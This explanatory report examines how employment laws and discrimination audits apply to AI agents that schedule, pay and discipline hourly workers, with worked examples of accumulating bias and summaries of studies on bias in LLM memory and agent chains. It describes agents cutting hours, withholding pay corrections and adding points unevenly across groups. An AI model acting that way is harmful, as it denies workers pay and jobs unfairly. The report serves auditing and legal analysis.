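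Illinois took a similar approach in HB 3773, whose amendments to the state's Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge or the "terms, privileges, or conditions of employment". They also may not use postal codes as a proxy for a protected group. The definition of AI includes systems that generate content or decisions, so a language-model agent fits it more easily than California's definition, which refers to "simplified output".

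Illinois employers must also notify employees when they use AI for any of these purposes, even if the agent only swaps shifts. The law doesn't require human review or outcome testing. A worker who learns that an agent sets the schedule still can't tell whether it gives her group fewer hours, because she sees only her own shifts.

### Colorado's exception for routine decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have made employers look for discrimination themselves, by requiring reasonable care to prevent it and annual impact assessments. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine,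 2026).

The replacement drops the duty of care and the assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce the new act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Workers can't sue under it, but Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) notes that they can still bring adverse-impact claims under ordinary discrimination law.

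Law360's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means For Employers* (2026) lists the rights individuals still have: notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data and human review. These rights depend on whether automated technology "materially influenced" a "consequential decision".

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a consequential decision as one that relates to access, eligibility, selection or compensation in a listed field, such as employment. The definition excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions", and Littler counts routine scheduling among them. Littler also reads the act as covering internal and external hiring. Discipline is harder to place, because a warning doesn't change a worker's pay or, by itself, her access to the job.

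The exclusion, however, covers a routine decision only if it does not materially influence eligibility, compensation or similar matters. Unlike a salaried manager, an hourly worker who loses a shift loses the pay for it, so her lawyer could argue that scheduling her is a decision about compensation. The employer could reply that this reading would leave no routine scheduling for the act to exempt in any shop or restaurant. Until the attorney general or a court settles this, employers can't be sure which reading applies.

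### High-risk systems and platform work in Europe

The EU's AI Act classifies whole systems instead of single decisions. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to make decisions affecting the terms of work, promotion or termination, to allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. An agent that sets hours and records lateness would probably fall into this category before it changed any shifts. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027.

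A vendor's system is exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". Filling in a missed clock-out from the rota might qualify. But a system that profiles people is never exempt, so an agent that estimates how reliable the worker is before filling in the time would not qualify.

Employers that use a high-risk system must inform workers and their representatives beforehand, and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. The vendor must examine the data used to develop the system for possible bias. Neither the employer nor the vendor has to publish anything like an impact ratio for the shifts or points the agent assigns in a particular workplace.

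The Platform Work Directive comes much closer to an audit of outcomes. It covers digital labour platforms, such as food-delivery and ride-hailing apps, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to automated systems that make or support decisions significantly affecting people's assignments, earnings, working time or accounts. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate the effects of individual decisions, including on equal treatment at work, and involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which may include changing the system or no longer using it.

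Only a person may decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can also ask the platform to explain automated decisions and to review them, and it must reply to a review request within two weeks.

A supermarket that schedules its own cashiers is not a digital labour platform, so the directive would not require it to evaluate an agent it bought to assign work, even if the agent did so in much the same way as a delivery app.

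### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers all employers. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. An employer can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the worker, if the worker explicitly consents or if another law allows it. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must let the worker obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

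In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for employers to avoid these rules by having a manager sign the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had ruled otherwise, neither company would have had to give her an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA said it hadn't made the decision.

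The same reasoning could apply to an attendance total. If managers dismiss nearly everyone who reaches ten points, the agent's count effectively decides the dismissal, and the manager's signature may not take the case outside Article 22. But SCHUFA's score was a single number that led straight to a refusal. The Court didn't consider a total built up from ten separate actions by an agent, each of which did little harm at the time. A worker could argue that the dismissal draws strongly on all ten actions, while the employer would argue that only the total matters.

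European data-protection authorities suggest in their guidance that a decision has a significant effect if it might greatly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. An agent's decision to move one shift by an hour usually has none of these effects.

Dutch courts have disagreed about whether repeated small decisions are significant enough to fall under Article 22. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on data requests by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber. It held that Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' earnings were significant enough, but found no evidence that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers was. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding on matching. A single ride is worth only a few euros, so the appeal ruling makes most sense if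 the significant effect comes from how the system distributes rides over time. That reading would help a shop worker whose hours an agent keeps trimming, but the ruling is only one national court's view of a platform.

### One shift change and a hundred

Suppose a part-time worker earns $20 an hour and normally works 25 hours a week. An agent cuts two hours from one of her shifts because it forecasts a quiet afternoon, and she loses $40. If it does this a hundred times over two years, she loses $4,000, or nearly 8% of her pay.

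An employer that used software to cut a worker's hourly rate by 8% would clearly be making a decision about compensation under Colorado's act. It is less clear whether the act covers a hundred shift changes that reduce her hours and cost her the same amount. Each change looks like routine scheduling, and the act's definition refers to "a decision, determination, or action" without specifying whether small ones add up. Article 22 of the GDPR also refers to a single decision. SB 947 does not count lost hours as discipline, however many cuts there are. Only the bill's general bans could help her, and she would have to show that the cuts broke some other law.

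Laws that apply by category avoid this problem. California's privacy rules cover the allocation of work however many hours are at stake, and the AI Act applies according to the system's purpose. Illinois law and California's civil-rights rules apply from the first two hours, but only if the cuts discriminate. Establishing that means comparing her hours with those of other groups, which neither law requires the employer to do.

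There is a practical case for thresholds. If the invented retailer had to send a notice and arrange a review for each of its agent's 50,000 yearly actions, every worker would receive about one notice a week, and most would stop reading them. This partly supports Newsom's complaint about unfocused notices. A law could instead require a review once a worker's total losses passed a set number of hours, dollars or points, but none of these laws does.

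The table assumes that the agent acts without a manager's approval. The workers are ordinary employees, except in the row on platform work.

| Law | Shift change | Pay correction | Attendance point | Dismissal | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 (from July 2027) | General bans only | General bans only | Unclear | Yes | Human corroboration, notice afterwards, description of data |
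| California privacy rules (from January 2027 for existing users) | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Notice before use, explanation on request, risk assessment |
| California civil-rights rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No discrimination; testing counts as evidence |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No discrimination, notice of AI use |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Usually not | Probably, if material | Unclear | Probably | Notice, explanation, correction, human review |
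| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Probably | Probably, unless a narrow procedural task | Probably | Yes | Notice before use, human oversight, vendor's checks for bias in data |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, and a person must decide | Evaluation of outcomes every two years, explanation, review |
| GDPR Article 22 | Disputed | Depends on the effect | Unclear | Yes | Limits on sole automation; usually a right to human intervention |

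## Whether to test each action or the total effect on a worker

An auditor of an employment agent has to decide what to count. At the invented retailer, the auditor could judge each of the 50,000 actions by itself, compare all actions of one type, or add up what happened to each worker over the year. The auditor can reach a different conclusion with each method, even from the same records. American discrimination law also affects the choice, because it usually requires workers to show which of the employer's practices harmed them.

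### What a hiring audit takes for granted

The impact ratio works for hiring because each applicant normally gets one result. An agent acts on the same worker about 50 times a year, so the rate per action can differ from the rate per worker. Suppose 50 workers in group A are late once each and the agent excuses 30 of them. In group B, one worker is late 30 times and the agent excuses her every time, while 20 others are late once each and all get a point. The agent excused 30 of 50 late arrivals in both groups, which gives an impact ratio of 1. But it excused 30 of the 50 late workers in group A and only one of the 21 in group B.

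If the auditor counts workers instead, they must decide which workers to include. A hiring auditor starts with a list of applicants, but nobody applies for an extra Saturday shift that the agent offers by text. Suppose the agent texts 100 workers in each group, 80 in group A and 20 in group B reply in time, and half of those who reply get a shift. Among the workers who replied, the rate is 50% in both groups. Among everyone who got the text, it is 40% in group A and 10% in group B, a ratio of 0.25. If many workers in group B don't reply because they keep a Saturday Sabbath, comparing only those who replied hides this disparity.

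The agent's scheduling can also change which workers it considers for discipline. If it gives group B more shifts that start before the buses run, those workers will be late more often. An auditor who looks only at how the agent handles late arrivals may find equal treatment and miss that the agent's schedule caused the extra lateness.

Hiring audits also assume that one outcome is better than the other. Pay corrections can raise or lower pay, and the amounts matter. Suppose the agent makes 50 upward and 50 downward corrections in each group. In group A the upward corrections average $40 and the downward ones $10, while in group B the upward ones average $10 and the downward ones $40. Half the corrections are upward in both groups, but group A gains $1,500 and group B loses $1,500. This may still be fair if the retailer had overpaid group B, so the auditor has to compare the corrected pay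 with what each worker had earned.

Finally, a hiring audit describes one tool over the period that the data cover, but the retailer can rewrite its agent's instructions or change its language model during that period. Suppose that from January to June the agent gives group B three points per 100 shifts and group A two, and that after an update in July it does the reverse. If each group works the same number of shifts before and after the update, both have an annual rate of 2.5. The annual rates would hide the disparity that a worker in group B faced before reaching ten points in June. An auditor therefore needs separate results for each version of the agent.

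### Errors the agent leaves alone

A hiring tool gives every applicant a result, even if it's a rejection, but an agent may leave no record of a problem it never dealt with. Suppose the retailer's timekeeping software underpays 100 shifts in each group by $20 a shift, and the agent corrects 90 of these errors in group A and 60 in group B. All 150 corrections are right, so an auditor who checks only the corrections finds no mistakes. But the retailer still owes $200 to workers in group A and $800 to workers in group B.

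To find the missing corrections, the auditor needs a list of errors that doesn't come from the agent, for example by recalculating everyone's pay from the clock records. The auditor then needs to find out why the agent missed more errors in group B. It may have opened those cases and wrongly decided that the pay was correct. Or it may act only when a worker complains, and workers in group B may complain less often because fewer of them speak fluent English. The employer could fix the second problem by having the agent check every shift.

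### What each unit of test can find

A test of single actions compares each one with the facts and the employer's rules. It is the best way to find plain errors, because it can show that a worker should not have received a specific disciplinary point. It reveals little about how the agent treats groups of workers.

Reading a random sample of 500 actions would also take 83 hours, at ten minutes each. Of the 50,000 actions the retailer's agent takes in a year, 140 wrongly add a point for an absence that family-leave law protects. A sample of 500 would contain one or two of these on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none. If the auditor instead sampled 500 of the 2,800 protected absences, about 25 would have a wrongful point.

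Testing one type of action is closest to a hiring audit. The auditor can compare groups by how often the agent excuses lateness, or by how much of an underpayment it restores. The results are in the same unit, and the employer can see which rule or setting to examine. But the auditor can't see whether the same people lose out across different types of action.

In the following example, the agent causes three kinds of loss at the same rate in groups A and B. In group A the losses fall on different workers, while in group B all three fall on the same 40 workers.

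| | Group A (600 workers) | Group B (400 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a shift | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Lost pay through a wrong correction | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Received a wrongful point | 60 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| Had at least one of these losses | 180 (30%) | 40 (10%) |
| Had all three | 0 | 40 (10%) |

Separate tests of shifts, pay and points would each find an impact ratio of 1. Only a test of the total effect on each worker shows that 40 people in group B had all three losses. The auditor still has to choose the measure carefully, because group B looks better off if the measure is the number of people with at least one loss.

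A test of total effects is the only one of the three that measures accumulated harm directly, including harm from gaps too small to notice in any one action type. But it doesn't identify the cause. Group B may have fewer hours because the agent cut them, because a manager reduced the store's budget, or because more of the group's workers are students who asked for short weeks. A gain can also cancel out a loss, and there is no obvious way to add a disciplinary point to $40 of lost pay, so it is safer to report hours, money, points and dismissals separately.

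The audit should include everyone who worked during the year, even those who left, and adjust for how long each person was there. A worker who loses her job in March has only three months of losses, so without the adjustment she may look better off at the end of the year than a colleague who stayed. Leaving her out would remove one of the worst outcomes from the results.

These tests work best together. The totals show whether some workers are doing badly, the action types help locate the cause, and single actions show what went wrong. An employer that can run only one regular test would learn most from the totals, but a lawyer would probably start with the action types.

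### The "particular practice" rule

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, a worker who brings an adverse-impact claim must identify a "particular employment practice" that caused the difference between groups. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), most workers on an Alaskan cannery's production lines were non-white, while most of its better-paid jobs went to white workers. The Supreme Court held that these totals did not prove adverse impact, because they could have many innocent causes. It also worried that employers would adopt racial quotas if they could lose a case on totals alone.

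A worker at the retailer therefore has to show that group B ends the year with fewer hours and connect that gap to something the employer does, such as giving each open shift to whoever replies first.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion advising the EEOC, gives a practical reason for this rule. An employer can defend a practice as job-related only if it knows which practice is being challenged. Under the opinion, workers must also show that the practice itself caused the gap, not outside factors or the employer's other practices. At the retailer, outside factors would include the hours workers say they are available.

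The opinion doesn't mention an exception that Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. If a worker can show that the elements of a decision-making process "are not capable of separation for analysis", a court may treat the whole process as one practice.

An employer can also break the law even when the totals look fair. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required employees to pass a written test to be considered for permanent promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that this result cleared it of discrimination. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four, because Title VII protects each person's opportunity, and Black candidates who failed the test gained nothing when the state promoted other Black candidates.

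Under *Teal*, the retailer couldn't excuse biased attendance points by showing that group B got more overtime. An audit that tested only annual totals might miss this kind of violation. But in *Teal*, people who failed the test couldn't get the promotion at all, and the Court didn't consider an action that only cuts two hours from someone's week.

### Whether one agent is one practice

Suppose the agent gives group B slightly worse shifts, slightly more points and slightly slower pay corrections, but no gap is large enough to prove a claim on its own. Workers in group B would want to treat the whole agent as the practice they are challenging, so that they could rely on all three gaps together.

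Some good arguments support testing the total effect on a worker. One language model schedules, pays and disciplines her under one set of instructions. A bad rota can make her late, and lateness brings points. Because the agent reads its own earlier actions, those points can count against her when it assigns the next shifts. If she is dismissed and nobody can tell how much each step contributed, the exception for inseparable elements seems to apply.

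Under the 1991 act, courts may use only one memorandum as legislative history on this question. The memorandum allows courts to treat "functionally-integrated" practices as one practice. Its example is the height and weight minimums that Alabama used to measure prison guards' strength.

*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) may also help the workers, although the employer won. About 1.5 million women wanted to sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotions, but local managers had made most of those decisions at their own discretion. The Supreme Court blocked the joint lawsuit because it found no common policy or other "glue" to hold the reasons for so many decisions together. An agent that runs every store from the same instructions could be that glue, but the argument is weaker if each store's manager writes their own.

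A federal appeals court applied *Dukes* to linked decisions in *McReynolds v. Merrill Lynch* (2012). The brokerage let brokers choose their own teammates and distributed clients' accounts partly based on past success. Black brokers argued that they were left out of good teams, earned less as a result and then received fewer accounts. The court let them challenge the two company-wide policies together in a class action, even though individual brokers and managers had made many of the decisions.

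The retailer would answer that "the agent" is not a particular practice, any more than "the managers" would be. Shift offers and attendance points serve different business purposes, so the retailer would need a different defence for each. It can switch off one of the agent's tools and leave the others running, which suggests that the parts are separable. The action log also lists every step, so an expert could analyse each type of action separately. Workers would therefore find the exception harder to use if the log is detailed, though a poor log might make it easier.

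The employer's argument is stronger when two tasks share little except the software, as with pay corrections and shift offers, and the workers' argument is stronger when each action leads to the next. Late arrivals can lead to points, then warnings, then dismissal, so a court could treat the attendance process as a single practice without treating everything the agent does as one. An auditor can prepare for either view by testing linked action types both separately and together.

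No American court appears to have decided whether to test each action or the total effect on a worker when an agent does several personnel jobs. The closest case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns only hiring. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join one age-discrimination claim because they shared the question of whether Workday's AI recommendation system had an adverse impact on them.

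### Small harms and old ones

A worker may be able to base a claim of intentional discrimination on a single small action. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the police department transferred a female sergeant to a job with the same rank and pay but a less regular schedule that included weekends. The Supreme Court held that she had to show "some harm" to a term or condition of her job, but not significant harm.

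Lower courts have applied this broadly. Maatman, Coyle and Quay (2026), in *EEOC Lawsuit Challenging Women-Only Corporate Retreat Survives Dismissal*, report that a federal appeals court thinks even a minor event can count if it leaves the worker "worse off". They also describe an October 2026 ruling against a Coca-Cola bottler that had invited only women to a two-day networking event. A male employee had missed the talks, the free hotel stay and possibly two paid days away from work. The judge considered these losses together and let the case continue.

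A shift cut that costs a worker $40 would probably meet this standard if the agent made it because of her sex. But *Muldrow* concerned intentional discrimination, and a worker who relies on adverse impact must still show a difference between groups. The Court also didn't address agents that react to a woman's name without being told to.

Time limits can prevent workers from adding up old losses. A worker must usually file a charge with the EEOC within 300 days, or 180 in states without a suitable agency. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), the Supreme Court held that this limit applies separately to each discrete act, such as a dismissal or a refused promotion. But many incidents of harassment can together make up one hostile work environment, and a worker can then include all of them if at least one happened within the time limit.

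Shift cuts look more like discrete acts than like harassment. The part-time worker lost $40 in each of a hundred shift changes over two years. If the cuts were evenly spaced, only about 41 fall within the last 300 days, so she could claim $1,640 of her $4,000. She could still use the older cuts as background evidence. In *Lewis v. Chicago* (2010), the Court added that an employer can violate the adverse-impact rule each time it applies a practice. A worker can therefore challenge the agent's latest use of an old rule, even if the deadline for challenging the rule's introduction has passed.

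The deadline for filing a claim is more generous for pay. Under the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, it restarts with each pay cheque that reflects a discriminatory pay decision, and a worker can recover up to two years of back pay. This could help someone whose pay the agent keeps calculating wrongly. But some courts apply the act only to unequal pay for similar work, so it may not cover a cut in hours.

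An auditor looking for accumulated harm should total the agent's effects on the worker over the full two years, even if a legal claim might cover only the last 300 days. A separate total for those 300 days helps the employer estimate its legal exposure.

### What federal agencies still enforce

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the adverse-impact rule. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using it and gave the EEOC and the Justice Department 45 days to review their existing cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Bars Disparate Impact Use From EEOC, DOJ Bias Cases* (2025).

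In September 2025, an internal memo told EEOC staff to close nearly all charges based solely on adverse impact by the end of the month. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that the workers would receive letters giving them 90 days to sue. Charges that also allege intentional discrimination stay open, but Littler says staff must investigate only the intentional discrimination claim.

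Leah Cross, a delivery driver for Amazon, complained that strict delivery quotas made it difficult or impossible to use a bathroom during a shift, and that this harmed women more than men (National Law Review, *Final Impact?*, 2025). The EEOC closed her charge on 29 September 2025, and she sued the agency. A judge dismissed that lawsuit in November because she had not shown that the closure injured her in a way that let her sue, but noted that she could still sue Amazon (Elsheikh, *Cross v. U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, 2025).

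The June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel would also make such lawsuits harder to win. It argues that Title VII covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that an employer need only show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. An employer could easily show this for an agent that cuts shifts on quiet afternoons. The worker would also have to prove that another method would work just as well and produce a smaller difference between groups. If courts accepted this view, an employer that had never tested its agent might face less legal risk than one that found a gap and ignored an equally good alternative.

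The opinion also affects what an employer can do after an audit. Under it, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. The opinion relies partly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held that the city could not do this without strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for adverse impact. The retailer takes a greater legal risk if it adjusts its agent's lateness threshold until two racial groups have equal totals than if it stops the agent from adding points for protected absences, which corrects an error for everyone.

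Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) carries the abstract of a reply by law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson. They argue that the adverse-impact rule is in the text of Title VII and doesn't require racial proportionality. They also say that the Justice Department offers no evidence that the rule forces employers to discriminate, and that its opinion doesn't bind the courts. The last point is little disputed. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) also notes that the opinion leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place. Those state laws include the rules in Illinois and California.

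The Justice Department's opinion does not address federal age-discrimination claims, but the president's order covers every law with an adverse-impact rule, so an older worker would also have to sue without the EEOC's help.

Losing the EEOC matters because it can demand records covering a whole workforce. The annual report that the agency proposes to abolish could not replace those records. The report counts workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It would show how many women the retailer employs, but not how many shifts or points the agent gave them.

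A private lawsuit can force an employer to hand over such records, but it is expensive. Workers who win an adverse-impact case under Title VII can recover lost pay and legal costs, but not damages for distress or punitive damages. Many workers have also signed agreements to settle disputes individually in private arbitration, and the Supreme Court upheld such agreements in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). A worker bound by one would need a statistical analysis of the whole workforce to prove a $1,640 claim.

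## How small differences add up

A difference between groups can look trivial in one action but become serious over a year. Lost hours and pay can accumulate. A process with several steps can filter out slightly more of one group at each step. A fixed limit, such as dismissal at ten points, can turn a slight difference in points into a large difference in dismissals. An agent's actions can also change the records it uses for later actions.

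### Lost hours and pay

Suppose the invented retailer's agent gives workers in group B 2% fewer hours than equally available workers in group A. Someone who would otherwise work 25 hours a week gets 24.5. At $20 an hour, she loses $10 a week, or $520 a year, and the 400 workers in group B together lose $208,000 a year. The ratio of group B's hours to group A's stays at 0.98 all year, so an auditor who looks only at the ratio won't see these losses accumulate.

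Random errors add up more slowly than consistent ones because they partly cancel. Suppose the agent gets a worker's pay wrong by $10 in each of 50 actions a year, and is equally likely to overpay or underpay her. After n actions, her total error has a standard deviation of $10 × √n, which is $71 for 50 actions. If the agent also underpays workers in group B by $2 every time, each of them loses $2 × n, or $100 after 50 actions. The $2 loss is much smaller than the $10 error in any one action, but its total overtakes the typical random total after 25 actions, or about six months.

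### Five steps in a row

Some outcomes depend on several steps. To work an extra shift, a worker may have to be on the agent's list of trained staff, receive the offer, reply in time, rank high enough among those who replied, and still have the shift when the day comes. Suppose 80% of group A and 76% of group B get through each step. Every step then has an impact ratio of 0.76/0.80, or 0.95, and easily passes the four-fifths rule. The whole process fails it:

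Group A: 0.80⁵ = 0.328

Group B: 0.76⁵ = 0.254

Impact ratio: 0.254 ÷ 0.328 = 0.95⁵ = 0.77

About 197 of the 600 workers in group A get an extra shift, and 101 of the 400 in group B. At group A's rate, 131 workers in group B would get one.

With four steps the ratio would have been 0.81, which passes. If each step had a ratio of 0.98, the overall ratio would fall below 0.80 after 12 steps. The ratios multiply even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each step's rate counts only the people who reached that step. If the auditor divides by the whole group every time, the last step's ratio is already 0.77, and multiplying would count the early losses more than once.

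### A limit of ten points

Suppose the retailer's workers average 4.0 attendance points a year in group A and 4.6 in group B, a difference of 15%. If points arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number each worker collects follows a Poisson distribution. For a worker who averages m points, the chance of reaching ten, and so losing the job, is:

1 − (the sum of e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k! for k from 0 to 9)

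That comes to 0.8% in group A and 2.0% in group B, so the 15% gap in points becomes a 2.4-fold gap in dismissals. The retailer would dismiss about five people a year from group A and eight from group B, although group B is smaller.

The table shows how the result changes with the limit.

| Limit | Group A reaching it | Group B reaching it | Group B's risk relative to A's | Impact ratio for staying below it |
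|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 37% | 49% | 1.3 | 0.82 |
| 8 points | 5.1% | 9.5% | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 10 points | 0.8% | 2.0% | 2.4 | 0.99 |

As the limit moves further above the average, the gap in harm widens while the impact ratio gets closer to 1. The four-fifths rule is therefore least useful for the most damaging penalties, at least if the auditor counts keeping a job as the favourable outcome.

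The 2.4-fold figure assumes that everyone in a group has the same average yearly count. In a real workplace, averages differ because, for example, some workers live nearby and others take two buses. If such differences roughly double the variance of the yearly counts, about 4.6% of group A and 7.6% of group B reach ten points. The gap shrinks to 1.6-fold, but many more people lose their jobs. Group B then loses 12 more workers a year than it would at group A's rate, up from about five.

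Wrongful points can have the same effect on a smaller scale. The agent wrongly gives workers in group B an average of 0.2 points a year for protected absences, compared with 0.1 in group A. If the groups were otherwise equal, averaging 4.1 points in group B and 4.0 in group A, the extra 0.1 points would raise group B's risk of dismissal by about a sixth under the Poisson model. In a group of 400, that would be roughly one extra dismissal every two years.

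### Records that shape later decisions

Losing shifts once can also make a worker more likely to lose them again. Suppose an agent offers spare shifts first to whoever completed the most shifts last month. If it gives a worker fewer shifts in January, she will be further down the list in February, even though she worked every shift she was given.

In a simple model, the agent's bias cuts group B's hours by one percentage point each month, and a fraction f of the existing gap carries over from the month before:

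Next month's gap = f × this month's gap + 1 point

| Fraction carried over (f) | Gap after 12 months | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | Stays at 2% |
| 0.8 | 4.7% | Levels off at 5% |
| 1.0 | 12% | Grows by a point a month |
| 1.1 | 21% | Grows faster and faster |

When f is below 1, the gap settles at 1/(1 − f) points. If the retailer then fixes the agent's bias, half the gap in group B's hours remains after about three months with f at 0.8, and with f at 1 the gap never closes. The retailer could remove most of this feedback by ranking workers on the share of their scheduled shifts that they completed, because a worker who gets fewer shifts can still complete all of them.

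Experiments with language models suggest that an agent's memory can create another kind of feedback. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, connected six models to memory systems that store past conversations. Over 100 exchanges, they added prejudiced remarks to up to 30% of otherwise ordinary questions. Every 20 exchanges, they asked the model to score people who differed only in a characteristic such as race or age, for example by predicting their salaries.

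DeepSeek-V3.1 was among the models most affected. With one memory system, the standard deviation of groups' average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 5.65 points over 80 exchanges. GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash changed little. When a separate model without memory labelled the biased memories before DeepSeek used them, the increase fell to 2.55 points. The bias came from the users' remarks, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent becomes biased by reading its own records. But an employment agent that stores managers' notes could pick up similar remarks.

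Passing a decision from one agent to the next can also strengthen an initial preference. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, asked chains of four agents to choose between three people of different ages, sexes and races. Each agent read the reasoning of those before it, and the preferences became more lopsided along the chain. This may happen because the agents grow more confident, and isn't necessarily a sign of bias. The agents did favour younger people, women and Black people overall, but the study used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o.

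### How fair parts combine unfairly

In the five-step example, an auditor could have seen the small gap at each step. But Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that parts with no unfairness can also produce an unfair whole. Their standard was individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of being chosen for it, and that equally suited people have equal chances.

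The trouble starts when two tasks compete for the same person. Suppose the retailer's agent chooses staff for a stock count and for paid training, both on Saturday morning. Two workers, Ana and Beth, are equally suited to the training, so each has a 40% chance of selection. Ana is better at stock counts and has a 50% chance of being picked for that, against Beth's 30%. If the stock count takes priority, their chances of training are:

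Ana: (1 − 0.50) × 0.40 = 0.20

Beth: (1 − 0.30) × 0.40 = 0.28

Both selection rules are fair on their own, but Ana gets less training because of a skill unrelated to training. If the agent picks one group more often for stock counts, that group will also fall behind in training. Dwork and Ilvento proved that this kind of conflict can arise for any two tasks that distinguish between people, whatever rule settles the ties.

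They also propose choosing a task for each person at random and then applying only that task's selection rule. If each task is equally likely to be chosen, Ana and Beth both have a 20% chance of training. But the agent selects fewer people overall this way, so the retailer may have to repeat the process to fill its places.

Repeated attempts can create a gap between groups that start out equal. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of success, while half of the other group has a 100% chance and half has 50%. Both groups average 75% on the first attempt. After two attempts, 93.75% of the first group have succeeded at least once, compared with 87.5% of the second. No two people's chances have moved further apart, so the group comparison is a poor guide here to how differences between individuals have changed.

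A fix aimed at a whole group can also miss the people who need it. Dwork and Ilvento describe an employer whose job ads reach too few women because sellers of household goods outbid it to advertise to new mothers. The employer raises its bids for all women and reaches equal numbers of women and men, but most of the extra women are not mothers. An agent that equalizes men's and women's hours could do the same by giving the extra shifts to women who can work at short notice.

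Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts of a system separately does not reliably show whether the whole system is fair. Parts that look unfair can sometimes balance out.

### Small bias over many promotions

The best-known model of accumulating bias is a computer simulation that the psychologists Martell, Lane and Emrich published in 1996. Their imaginary company had eight levels and equally able men and women, but men received slightly higher performance ratings on average. The company repeatedly promoted its highest-rated employees to replace people who left. Women became scarcer towards the top because each promotion drew from a group that the same bias had already filtered.

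Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, rebuilt the model with specific kinds of bias, such as giving women less credit for a successful project and more blame for a failed one. The average bias was only 3%, and gender explained about 2% of the variation in credit. After 20 rounds of promotion, men still dominated the upper levels. The women who reached the top had more successful projects than the men there.

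Frequent small biases mattered more than rare large ones. A prestigious "stretch" project counted three times as much as an ordinary one, but the company assigned too few to affect every level. This gives auditors of employment agents a reason to examine routine shift changes as well as the few disputed dismissals.

In other simulations, a small bias alone was not enough to explain how few women reach senior jobs. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) tested biases of 1% and 5% in companies with 757 to 27,531 managers. Even at 5%, women's share of the upper levels stayed above the 17% that the simulation was meant to reproduce. When the companies had separate line and staff jobs but no bias, 25% to 30% of chief executives were women. Adding the 5% bias reduced this to 5% in the largest company and 10% in the smallest, where people faced fewer promotion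 contests on the way up.

*Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) repeated the 1996 simulation and found that its large gap takes decades of ordinary promotion rounds to appear. The gap also requires a constant difference in average ratings and a low, steady rate of departures unrelated to performance. When more people left, or when departures depended more on performance, the bias had less effect.

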